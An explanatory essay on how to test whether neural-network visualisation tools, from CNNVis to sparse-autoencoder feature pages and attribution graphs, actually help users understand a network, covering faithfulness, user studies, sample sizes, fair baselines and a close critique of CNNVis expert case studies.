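# Testing whether neural-network visualisation tools help their users understand a network

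## What do these tools show, and what are they said to be for?

A neural-network visualisation tool is software that displays a network's internal parts or activity so that a person can inspect them. Simple versions existed before deep learning took off, but the tools multiplied in the 2010s, when networks with many layers began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech and even their builders could not explain how. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the tools of that decade and grouped the reasons for building them into four: interpreting what a network has learned, debugging it, comparing it with other networks, and teaching people how networks behave. More recent tools mostly deal with large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Visualisation tools tend to come with a written statement of what a user should be able to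 do with them, and any test of a tool has to start from that statement.

### Inside a network

A network calculates in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the colour values of an image's pixels or codes for the letters of a word. Each later layer computes new numbers from the ones before it, and the last layer gives the answer, for instance a probability for each kind of object the network can classify. The part that computes a single number is a *unit*, or neuron, and the number it outputs is its *activation*. Every connection between two units has a *weight*, which sets how strongly the earlier unit's activation raises or lowers the later one's.

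The arithmetic is simple. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

activation = f(bias + weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a unit has a bias of 1 and two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −3. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the sum and the activation are both 2. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the unit outputs zero. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's answers are mostly right. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, nobody knows beforehand what any one unit will respond to.

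A network is hard to read because it contains so many of these sums. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics*, by Nie, Healey and colleagues, uses a small network that guesses the part of speech of a single word. It takes in 135 numbers, runs 75 pattern detectors over them, and passes the results to 100 units and then to 27 outputs, one per part of speech. There are 10,200 connections after the detectors alone. The language models that people now inspect have billions of weights.

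A *feature* is a pattern, in the input or in the network's own activity, that a unit responds to. In an image network, a unit can be a single neuron or a channel, which is the full set of neurons that apply the same detector at different positions in the picture. Features in image networks tend to grow more complex from layer to layer, starting with edges, then shapes and parts of objects, and finally whole objects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, that draws on earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Language models show a roughly similar progression. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that features in a language model's early layers commonly respond to particular tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Features in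 the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label, and those in the late layers often make a particular next token more likely.

Units and features do not match one to one. GoogLeNet also has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more patterns than they have units, and so spread each pattern across several units. Many researchers therefore now look for features in *directions*, which are fixed mixtures of the activations of many units, and treat the single unit as a special case.

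### What appears on the screen

The most direct display is a picture of what a unit responds to. It can be a set of real images that give the unit high activations, or a *feature visualisation*, which is a synthetic image made by the software. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how the software starts from random noise, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes, and repeats. Without further constraints this yields noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly, so makers add rules that favour smoother or more natural images. In one of the article's examples, a single synthetic image for a GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When several images were generated that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The real images that activated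 the unit included one of a spoon with much the same colour and texture as a dog's coat.

Node-and-edge diagrams draw the network itself, with a dot for each unit and a line for each connection. In TNNVis, built by Nie and colleagues, a user types a word and sees the activations along the way to the output as colours, and can compare two words in a single view. Thousands of lines make such a diagram hard to read, so TNNVis lets users hide whatever falls below a threshold. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for image networks that instead groups similar units and bundles the connections between groups.

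A two-dimensional map shows how similarly a layer responds to different inputs, but omits the connections between units. For each input, a layer of 100 units gives a list of 100 activations. An algorithm such as t-SNE plots each list as a point and is designed to place similar lists close together. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents ActiVis, a tool for Facebook staff that includes such maps. In the paper's main example, a network sorts questions into six types, such as questions about places or about numbers. Each dot on the map is one question, coloured by its true type. Where the colours mix, the layer does not separate the types well. In maps of three successive layers, the colours become more separate the closer the layer is to the output.

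A common display for language models is the feature page, which describes a single feature found by a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. An SAE is a second network that engineers train on the activations of one layer of the language model. It rewrites each list of activations as a few active features from a very large set, then rebuilds the original list from them. Google PAIR, a research group, explains that training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of too many features at once. On Neuronpedia, an open platform that in 2026 offers a search over more than 50 million features and similar vectors, a feature's page shows the texts in which it is most active, the tokens it most promotes, a measure of how often it is active, and a box where users can try their own text. The page for a feature that responds to cats, for example, would highlight "cat" and related words in its snippets.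 The feature's short label may come from an automatic labeller, though Ameisen and colleagues, who use a close relative of the SAE, generally found human labels more reliable.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows which of these features contributed to which later features, and to the output, for one input. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a small language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the right initial in the right place, and ends at the output "DAG". Another graph, for a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, has one path from Jordan to basketball and a parallel one from the word "sport" to sports in general.

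These drawings are heavily simplified versions of full graphs, which can have millions of lines. Automatic pruning removes about nine in ten of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about a fifth. The researchers then group the remaining nodes, often hundreds of them, by hand. When Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing such graphs of openly available models, it wrote in its announcement that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

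### Where stated requirements come from

A *stated requirement* is a need that a tool's makers say it must meet. Academic papers usually number their requirements R1, R2 and so on, and the makers usually arrive at the list by talking to a handful of intended users. Nie and colleagues met biweekly with three deep-learning experts and kept refining the list as they designed. Liu and colleagues talked every two weeks for a year with six researchers, three of whom co-authored the paper. Kahng and colleagues ran design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, and summarised the results as six challenges and three goals. For *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) interviewed three model developers, first about their daily work and the bugs they had struggled with, then about what they would expect from a debugging tool. Makers then tie each part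 of the design to an item on the list. In TNNVis, for example, colouring by activation is tied to R2, a view of the network's behaviour, and R3, help in finding regions of interest.

The items vary in how hard they are to meet. R1 for TNNVis is "Structural overview", meaning the number of layers and of units in each, which a correct drawing shows. R4 for CNNVis, "Revealing how low-level features are aggregated into high-level features", is much harder. R5 for iNNspector is "Guidance and Abnormality Detection", which came from the developers' wish for software that would catch careless mistakes, such as applying the same function twice after a layer.

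Interviews like these are decent evidence of what a few experts want, but thin evidence of what users in general want, and they don't show that a tool provides it. Spinner and colleagues report that at least one of their three developers preferred summaries and had no interest in weights or activations, while at least one other described work in which the detailed numbers were crucial. They still put "Inspection of Weights and Activations" on the list, as R4. They also presented early ideas for their system during the interviews, so part of the list may reflect plans they already had.

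Some tools do not come out of interviews. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) present a dashboard that finds units that respond to a given concept, and justify it by pointing to a gap in existing software. They demonstrate it themselves on a network that makes predictions from emergency-department records, where fewer than 1 per cent of units passed their statistical test for responding to specific diagnoses. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents a family of interface designs for image networks and calls them speculative.

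### Three uses, and who wants them

Three claimed uses recur across these papers. One is finding redundancy, meaning units or layers the network doesn't need. Hohman and colleagues describe DeepEyes, a tool meant to help model builders find and remove layers that are unnecessary and detectors that contribute nothing to the network's decisions. Liu and colleagues look for duplicates, because if several units have learned the same feature, some of them are probably superfluous. Model builders want to find redundancy because every extra unit uses memory and computing time.

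The use with the widest appeal is linking low-level features to high-level ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a photograph of a Labrador retriever as its running example. The user sees where in the picture a "floppy ear" detector was active and how much it contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever", and can then click back to the earlier detectors that fed it. The experts behind CNNVis wanted this to help them build better networks. Safety researchers want it because they need to know what steps led a language model to its output and whether any of them points to trouble. Neuronpedia hosts the results of a search through open models for features of "misaligned personas". The same kind of display also helps students learn about networks. Hohman and colleagues single out TensorFlow Playground, a web page on which a learner alters a tiny network and watches it train, as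 a favourite for building intuition.

The remaining use is exploring data, with the network used to sort and group the examples. Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user, Susan, who has trained the network that sorts questions into six types. On the map the types overlap. She opens the misclassified questions about numbers and finds that the network has classified many of them as requests for a description, and that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all the "What is" questions, sees no clear pattern in their activations, and decides to train new versions that take longer runs of words into account. This use suits data scientists and people who apply ready-made networks. Hohman and colleagues list their typical tasks in another tool, the Embedding Projector, as looking at a point's neighbours, finding clusters, and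 finding meaningful directions on the map.

### What "works" can mean

Someone who says that ActiVis works for exploring data may mean that the software has the functions for it. It draws the map, shows an example's activations when the user clicks, and lets the user define a group such as the "What is" questions. Anyone with access to the tool can check this in an afternoon.

The speaker may instead mean that the display is true of the network, a property called *faithfulness*. A flat map reduces a hundred numbers to two, so two dots can end up side by side even though the network treats their inputs differently. Attribution graphs raise the same worry more sharply, because Ameisen and colleagues draw them from a replacement model with more readable parts. Without correction, this model picks the same next token as the original only about half the time. They correct its errors for each input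 before drawing the graph, so that the outputs match exactly, but they point out that the two models may still reach the same output by different means. They therefore use a test that needs no users, altering features inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Or the speaker may mean that people who use ActiVis understand their network better than they would without it. Testing this claim requires a study with users and a *baseline*, the condition the tool is compared with, such as no tool or a simpler display.

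A yes to any one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. A graph with hundreds of nodes may be accurate but not help its reader understand the network. A crude map may misplace many dots and still help someone like Susan find the "What is" questions, which she can then read for herself. Olah and colleagues observed in 2020 that the field had no shared way of judging its work. Some researchers, often from deep learning, wanted benchmarks, and others, from human-computer interaction, leaned towards user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed treating claims about a network as statements that an experiment can refute, as natural science treats claims about an organism. They also thought that the usual standards measured whether a method was useful more often than whether people learned anything true from it.

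Requirement lists rarely make clear what a tool must do to meet them. For example, R4 of CNNVis concerns how low-level features combine into high-level ones. A tool could satisfy it by drawing lines between the layers, by drawing lines that correctly show how the features combine, or by drawing lines from which an expert learns something.

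## What would show that a requirement has been met?

Evidence that a tool meets R4 of CNNVis in the most modest sense is not evidence that the tool meets R4 in the most ambitious sense. Visualisation researchers and machine-learning researchers have each developed a scheme for matching tests to claims. The two schemes overlap only partly, and evaluating a tool that displays a neural network requires both.

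### Four ways for a design to fail

*A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) splits visualisation design into four decisions: which users and which of their problems to address, which data and operations would help, how to draw the data and let people interact with the drawing, and how to compute it all. Munzner sums up how each decision can go wrong as a remark to the designer: "they don't do that", "you're showing them the wrong thing", "the way you show it doesn't work" and "your code is too slow".

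A tool for finding redundant units may fail to help developers for several reasons. They may never look for such units, because it is easier to train a smaller network and check whether it performs as well. If they do look, the tool may show how active each unit is, when they need to know how the network would behave without that unit. Or it may show the right quantity in colours that nobody can tell apart, or take an hour to draw the picture.

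Munzner pairs each failure with its own tests. Designers should interview and observe people to find out whether they have the problem. Munzner considers asking people to introspect about their needs notoriously insufficient, which is a reason for caution about requirement lists drawn mostly from meetings with experts. The intended users have to try the tool on their own work, preferably in a long field study, to establish whether it shows the right data. A laboratory experiment that measures errors and time can test how the data is drawn. In one that Munzner cites, people analysed trends faster from static pictures than from animations. Timing the code is enough to test whether it is too slow.

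According to Munzner, weak papers often claim success on one of these points but test another. Measuring how fast the software runs does not show that people can read the drawing. A laboratory study in which the researchers set the tasks cannot show that anyone has those tasks in real life.

The decisions are nested, so an early mistake undermines the later ones. For example, people can find a web page without a map of the links between pages, but many early designers of web visualisations assumed that people who got lost online needed one. Even a well-drawn map only gave them more to think about. The nesting also makes bad results hard to interpret. If users do poorly with a tool, the idea behind it may be wrong, or the idea may be sound but the software too slow.

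A t-SNE map of a layer or an attribution graph needs a separate test of faithfulness, one that involves the network, because nobody can tell whether such a picture is right by looking at it. Munzner says little about code that computes the wrong thing, and suggests that readers can check for this by looking at the resulting pictures. That is reasonable for a family tree, one of the paper's examples, because a reader can work out what the right drawing would be.

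### Tests with people and tests without

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complain that much of the field relies on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three levels of evaluation instead, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For instance, researchers would test an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose patients by having doctors use it to diagnose patients. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit members of the public, who are cheaper and more numerous than specialists. For example, in what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual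 simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. Researchers score the explanation on a stand-in for quality, such as how few features it uses.

Going down these levels makes a test cheaper and its result less direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a stand-in is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, though they also allow it for methods that are still immature and where human experiments would be unethical. For example, the training of sparse autoencoders favours short lists of features, which look easier to read than long ones. But a high sparsity score is not evidence that people understand the features unless someone has checked that people understand sparser lists better.

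Tests of faithfulness also don't need human participants, but they are not stand-ins in this sense, because whether a display matches the network matters in its own right, regardless of how many people find the display helpful.

### Five steps of evidence

Together the schemes suggest five steps, ordered roughly by how much they demand of a tool:

1. The function is present. The software draws the thing that the requirement mentions.
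2. The display is faithful. To test this, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest correlating the importance that a method assigns to parts of a network with the measured effect of intervening on those parts.
3. People read the display correctly. Shown the screen, they can say what it depicts.
4. People do a task better with the tool than with a baseline. The gain is the tool's *uplift*. Barez and colleagues define one version of it as the probability of predicting the model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus the probability without one.
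5. People benefit in their ordinary work, on problems they chose themselves.

Not every requirement needs all five kinds of evidence. A tool meets R1 of TNNVis, the structural overview, if its diagram is correct and people can read it. A requirement to "reveal" how features combine is about what people learn, so it needs at least evidence of uplift.

Passing one step does not guarantee passing the next. A program can draw lines between layers that have nothing to do with how the layers interact, for example because of a bug or a poor approximation. People can misread an accurate display, perhaps by taking a thick line to mean that one unit causes another to fire when the thickness shows only how often the two are active together. They can also read a display correctly and gain nothing, because a table would have given them the answer as quickly or because the answer does not help with their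 task. A tool that does well in a laboratory study may still go unused elsewhere, since the study gave users a question, a network of convenient size and an hour set aside for the work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against the shortcut of evaluating explainable AI with simplified tasks or users' own opinions of how well they did.

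A tool can also fail an early step and pass a later one, as a crude map does when it leads someone like Susan to the "What is" questions. Imperfect faithfulness is tolerable for exploring data, as long as the user checks each discovery against the data. It is much more dangerous for claims about how the network works, because the display is often the user's only evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their outputs are and pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which favours persuasive explanations.

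Evidence from ordinary work is the hardest to get. Download counts are easy to collect, but Munzner calls adoption a weak signal because many good tools are not widely adopted and some bad ones are. Adoption does show what people do when nobody has asked them to use the tool. Field studies are more informative, but in 2009 Munzner thought they were far too rare.

### An invented example

Suppose a tool draws the units of an image classifier and the connections between its layers, and the tool's makers adopt requirement R4 from CNNVis, which concerns how low-level features combine into high-level ones. The study below is made up, including the numbers.

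Participants try to work out which earlier units a later unit depends on. Each participant gets 12 later units (one might respond to cars, for example). For each later unit, they see ten units from an earlier layer and pick the three they think contribute most to it.

The researchers find the correct answers by testing the network directly, without using the tool. They silence one candidate at a time (an *ablation*), run the same 1,000 photographs through the network, and record how far the later unit's average activation falls. The correct candidates are the three that cause the largest falls when silenced. If two candidates do the same job, silencing either one may change little, because the other still does it. The researchers therefore silence pairs as well, and drop any later unit for which the answer is unclear.

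A second group of participants serves as the baseline. They get the same example images for every unit and the same connection weights, but in a sortable table instead of a diagram. Each correct pick earns a point, for a maximum of 36. Someone who guesses is right three times in ten and scores about 11.

The makers must also say before the study what result would count against their claim. Suppose they decide that a gain of less than 3 points over the table would not make the tool worth learning. After the study, the researchers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups' averages, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies below 3 points, the study has refuted the claim that the diagram brings a worthwhile gain. If the interval includes both 0 and 3, the study is inconclusive, and the makers should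 not report it as a success or a failure.

Two simple additions would help to explain a bad result. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers can compare the lines in the diagram with the ablation results. They can also ask participants a few questions about the diagram alone, such as which candidate has the thickest line to the car unit. A participant who answers these correctly but still picks the wrong candidates has correctly read a diagram that misrepresents the network, while one who answers them incorrectly has trouble reading it.

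### How many people a study needs

People vary widely in how well they do on such tasks, so researchers have to separate the tool's effect from those differences. Statisticians express the effect as d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If d is 0.5, the average person with the tool scores higher than about 69 per cent of the people without it.

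By convention, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (its *power*) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it does not (its *significance level*). With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, the estimated difference between the averages has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of s × √(2/n). To count as significant, the estimate must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Since the true difference is d × s,

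d × s = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended that statisticians memorise the rounded version. Without the rounding, it gives these group sizes:

| d | Share of the baseline group that the average tool user outscores | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 392 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 25 |
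| 1.0 | 84% | 16 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Lehr calculates that 100 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points if the outcome is either right or wrong.

In the invented study, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The 3-point threshold is then a d of 0.5, so the researchers need about 63 people per group. The confidence interval will then extend about 2.1 points either side of the observed difference. An observed gain of half a point gives an interval from −1.6 to 2.6, which refutes the claim because the whole interval is below 3 points. A gain of 1.5 points gives an interval from −0.6 to 3.6, which rules out neither no benefit nor a benefit of 3 points. A gain of 4 points gives an interval from 1.9 to 6.1, which is good evidence that the diagram helps, but not that it helps by as much as 3 points.

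Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest effect that a study with n people per group can reliably detect, d = 4/√n. For five people per group that is 1.8 standard deviations, which means the average tool user would have to score higher than about 96 per cent of the baseline group. The true figure is even larger, because the formula overstates the power of very small studies. Few papers report the smallest effect they could have detected. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does, giving it as 2.20 questions out of 13 for a study of 61 people.

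Small groups are still useful for finding faults. If a problem affects 31 per cent of users, the chance that five users all miss it is 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent, so at least one will run into it about 84 per cent of the time. The 31 per cent is an average over many projects that the usability expert Jakob Nielsen and the psychologist Thomas Landauer studied. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) concluded that instead of one large test, designers should run several tests of five people each and fix the problems they find after each one.

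The 84 per cent figure is less dependable than it looks. A problem that affects only one user in ten has a 41 per cent chance of appearing in a test with five users. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, object that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how much users differ in the problems they reveal. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 per cent of the problems, and others only 55 per cent. Every group of 20 found at least 95 per cent.

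A test with five users can reveal usability problems, but it is too small to measure a benefit. If even one person cannot find the zoom button, the problem exists. A benefit is a difference between averages, and the averages of five people vary too much from sample to sample. In the invented study, five people per group would give a confidence interval of almost 9 points either side, so an apparent gain of 8 points would be compatible with no gain. Nielsen was clear that these small tests are meant to improve a design, not just to document its weaknesses.

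### What makes a baseline fair

A tool can beat a bad baseline without being any good. Suppose the baseline group sees only the network's outputs, while the tool's users see example images, weights and a diagram. If the tool's users do better, the only reason may be the example images, which a plain web page could have shown them. A test of the diagram needs to give both groups the same information in different forms.

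Both groups also need comparable training and the same amount of time. Makers know their own tool well and tend to teach it well. A half-hour introduction to the tool can also teach people about neural networks, so the baseline group should get that lesson too. A study that aims to predict ordinary use should count the time spent learning the tool, because ordinary users will have to learn it as well.

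Researchers should assign people to groups at random, because volunteers who choose the new tool may already be keener or more expert. If everyone used both tools, the study would need fewer participants, since each person serves as their own comparison. But people would still remember what they learned about a network from the first tool when they used the second. Using new networks in the second session solves part of this problem, though people would still carry over general lessons.

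The test's wording can also favour one side. After their study, Lincroft and colleagues found that one question used a term that only users of the rival tool had learned, so they reported the result both with and without that question. In the invented study, the researchers should avoid asking about "thick lines" when they compare the groups, because the table has none.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing a tool with no tool shows whether it is better than nothing, and comparing it with a table of the same data shows what the drawing adds. To show that a tool improves professional practice, researchers must compare it with what professionals already do. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, similarly distinguish a case in which a tool helped, which proves only that it can help, from evidence that it helps on average. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding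 comparison with explanations written by a human.

Experiments on the network need controls as well. Silencing any 20 units may damage a network, so damage from silencing the 20 units a tool picked out is weak evidence that the tool chose well. Barez and colleagues recommend silencing randomly chosen sets of the same size for comparison. A user study could use a similar control by giving a third group a diagram with shuffled lines. If that group did as well as the one with the real diagram, the benefit would have to come from something other than the information in the lines, perhaps from looking at the example images for longer.

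### Can a score measure understanding?

A researcher might still object that understanding a network is not the same as scoring well on a task. Hohman and colleagues noted in their survey that interpretability has no agreed definition, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say that we have no complete way of stating what knowledge is. Even Munzner, whose scheme depends on breaking work down into simpler operations, concedes that complex sensemaking probably cannot be broken down completely.

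The objection is a reasonable one to make against any single score. In the invented study, a participant could score well by always choosing the three thickest lines, without knowing anything about what the units detect. Another could have a good idea of how the network recognises cars but lose points for misjudging the third-largest contributor. Even a participant who correctly identifies the contributors may not know how they combine, such as whether the car unit responds only to wheels and windows together or to either one alone.

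A good reply is to use several different tasks. Barez and colleagues list four kinds: predicting what the model will do on new inputs, identifying the cause of an error, proposing a fix that researchers then try out, and writing explanations that researchers compare for agreement. For the car unit, researchers could show users photographs with the wheels, the windows or both painted out, and ask how the unit's activation will change. Users can't answer that by always choosing the thickest line. Someone who does well on this task, on the original one and on diagnosing a misclassified van has probably understood something, whatever the right definition of understanding turns out to be. The agreement task is the weakest of the four, since people can agree on a wrong explanation.

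Testing users on several tasks costs more than testing them on one. Researchers who make many comparisons will also find some that favour the tool by chance, so they need to name the main ones in advance. Results also depend on users' expertise, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

Set tasks also miss discoveries that nobody anticipated, because whoever writes a test has to know the answers. Such discoveries are a large part of why scientists look inside networks, so there is good reason to watch experts use a tool as well as to score people on tasks. The tool should still be scored, because if its makers say that it helps people understand their networks better, they should be able to name something that those people can predict, explain or repair better than before.

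## What can an expert case study show?

Most makers of these tools test them by watching experts. In an *expert case study*, one or a few specialists use the tool on a network, and the makers describe what the specialists noticed, what they concluded and sometimes what they did about it. CNNVis is a good example because Liu and colleagues reported more than most makers do, including error rates for eight networks and a repair that worked, so a reader can compare each finding with the evidence behind it.

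### Five requirements and six experts

CNNVis groups similar units and, for each group, shows the patches of training images that most activate a few representative units. The lines between groups show the weights, green for positive and red for negative. Lines with small weights stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

| Requirement | What CNNVis provides | What the experts did with it |
|---|---|---|
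| R1, an overview of learned features | Groups of units with their image patches | E2 saw stripes and colour patches in early layers and objects such as cars in late ones |
| R2, changing the groups by hand | Dragging units from one group to another | E2 moved a colour-patch detector out of a group of stripe detectors |
| R3, several facets of each unit | A switch between image patches and a grid of activations | E2 compared similar units, and E3 found units that never activated |
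| R4, how low-level features combine into high-level ones | Bundled lines between groups | Both looked at whether weights were positive or negative |
| R5, debugging information | Lines recoloured to show, for example, how much each weight is changing | E3 saw that most weights had almost stopped changing |

Two of the six experts, E2 and E3 in the paper, carried out the case studies. Liu and colleagues do not say whether either is among the three who co-authored the paper, but both helped to set the requirements, and E3 built the network that the sessions start from. The case studies overlap with the reasons given for the requirements. Liu and colleagues justify R2 with a story about E2 finding a colour-patch detector among stripe detectors and moving it, and what looks like the same event appears in the case study as a use of the tool. They support R5 with E3's remark that he often looks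 at debugging information when a training run fails, and E3's case study is about a failed run. At most, the sessions show that CNNVis does what E2 and E3 wanted.

The experts needed an hour or two to get used to CNNVis, and two of them at first mistook a rectangle representing a group of units for a single unit.

R4 has the least support. The lines between layers were useful in both sessions, but only for their colours. E2 did find wheels among the early features that cars and trucks share, but in the reported sessions no one traced which early units make up a particular late one. For R4, then, the sessions show little more than that CNNVis draws the lines.

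### Lookalike units in a wide network

In their session, E2 used CNNVis to compare a base network with versions of other widths (units per layer) and depths (number of layers). The base network has ten convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors all over the image, and it sorts small photographs into ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck.

| Network | Error on test images |
|---|---|
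| Base | 11.33% |
| Four times as wide | 12.33% |
| Twice as wide | 11.47% |
| Half as wide | 12.61% |
| A quarter as wide | 17.39% |
| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% |
| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% |

Some of these differences may be luck. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design end with different error rates. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) trained the base design five times in *Interactive Demo*, a short companion paper on CNNVis, and got an average error of 11.45 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. If each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the other designs vary about as much, then the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 0.33 × √2, or 0.47 points. The 20-layer network's extra 3.4 points of error is far too large a difference to be luck. The widest network's extra point is a little over two standard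 deviations, so it is probably real. The 7-layer network's extra 0.6 points could easily be chance.

E2 nevertheless explained why the 7-layer network did worse. He found more "impure" groups in its last layers, whose units respond most to images from different classes, and concluded that the network was too shallow to tell similar classes apart. He may have been right about the groups, but an expert who knows which network did worse can usually find something on the screen to explain it.

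The widest network had overfitted, meaning it fitted its training images much better than new ones. E2 looked at its late layers and saw little difference from the base network. In the early layers he immediately found several units with nearly identical image patches. He then switched to the grid of activations, saw that many units in the group also had very similar activations, and concluded that some were redundant.

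The session is good evidence that the wide network contains units that look alike. Only an ablation could show whether the network can do without them, and Liu and colleagues do not report one. E2's check is also limited, because the grid shows only each unit's average activation on each of the ten classes. A detector of horizontal stripes and a detector of vertical stripes could both average 0.3 on cars while responding to different cars. The matching image patches make this less likely, but they come from the same activations, so they are not independent confirmation.

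It is also unclear whether the lookalikes are related to overfitting, since wide networks may have them anyway. In the companion paper, an expert widened a small network for handwritten digits to four times its size and again found many early units with very similar activations. The wider network's error was 0.87 per cent, the same as before, and the expert could not tell from the numbers whether it was overfitting more than the original.

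E2 said that CNNVis could guide him to the layers he should narrow or remove, which would be valuable, but he did not try narrowing them. A simple test would have been to narrow the layers he picked in one copy of the network, narrow other layers by the same amount in a second copy, and compare the errors. The half-width network in the table cannot replace this test because all of its layers are narrower.

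### Redundant layers in a deep network

The finding about depth has a better argument behind it. When E2 opened the 20-layer network, he saw a run of consecutive layers in which almost all the lines were green. He reasoned from the arithmetic of the network. Each of these layers receives numbers that are zero or higher, because the activation function before it turns negative sums into zero. If nearly all the weights are positive, nearly all the sums are positive too, and the next activation function leaves them unchanged. The layer then does almost nothing except multiply and add. Two such layers in a row, with weights W₁ and W₂, turn an input x into

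W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

which a single layer with the weights W₂W₁ could do just as well. E2 concluded that some of the layers were redundant and that the redundancy might be hurting the network's performance.

The first conclusion follows if the weights are almost all positive, which anyone can check without a display by counting them. The researchers could easily have tested this conclusion by replacing the run of green layers with one layer and checking whether the network still gave much the same answers. They report no such test, and the few negative weights might matter.

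The second conclusion is much less certain. A 20-layer network can perform badly because it is hard to train, and the positive weights could be a result of that difficulty, not its cause. The companion paper adds some support, since an expert saw the same pattern in a digit network with eight convolutional layers instead of two. The deeper network's error was 1.00 per cent, compared with 0.87 per cent for the two-layer one, a difference of 13 images in a test set of 10,000. Liu and colleagues also note that the findings about depth agree with earlier research. This makes E2's interpretation more plausible, but it also means that his session tested whether CNNVis can display a problem researchers already knew about.

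### The stalled training run

E3 brought a real problem. He had changed the base network's loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and had changed the function at its output to match. The network stopped improving long before it performed well. The makers gave him a CNNVis display of the network at that point.

He first coloured the lines by how much each weight was changing. The lines beyond the top two layers were barely visible, so those weights had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the lines by the weights themselves and saw that the great majority were negative. The grid of activations showed groups of units that output zero for every class, and the share of such units grew from the early layers to the late ones. His explanation was that the inputs to each layer are zero or higher, so mostly negative weights give mostly negative sums, which the activation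 function turns into zeros. A unit that outputs zero gets no updates in training, so it cannot recover.

E3's remedy was *batch normalisation*, which rescales the sums inside a layer, using their average and spread over a batch of training examples, so that they should no longer be nearly all negative. He added it throughout the network. The network now trained, and reached an error of 9.43 per cent. (Subramonyam and Hullman describe the repair as lowering the error by 9 per cent, but 9.43 per cent is where the error ended up.)

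This is the best evidence in the paper, because E3 acted on his diagnosis and the action could have failed. But batch normalisation was already a standard remedy. Liu and colleagues themselves describe normalisation as a way to speed up training and make it less likely to get stuck. A developer with no idea what was wrong might well have tried it, and it might have worked for a reason other than the one E3 gave. Checking whether the silent units had become active again in the repaired network would have tested his diagnosis more specifically, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing this. They also showed E3 only a snapshot from after the run had stalled, so he could not see whether the negative weights appeared before or after the trouble began.

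The repaired network's 9.43 per cent is also hard to interpret. It is better than the base network's 11.33 per cent, but the two networks differ in both loss function and normalisation. Adding batch normalisation to the base network would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to E3's problem.

On the other hand, E3 supplied a rough baseline. He said he had worked on the problem for a long time, inserting code to print debugging information, and had given up. He then solved it with CNNVis. As evidence about one person and one problem, this is fairly persuasive, though he was also coming back to the problem fresh, and the tool's makers provided the display.

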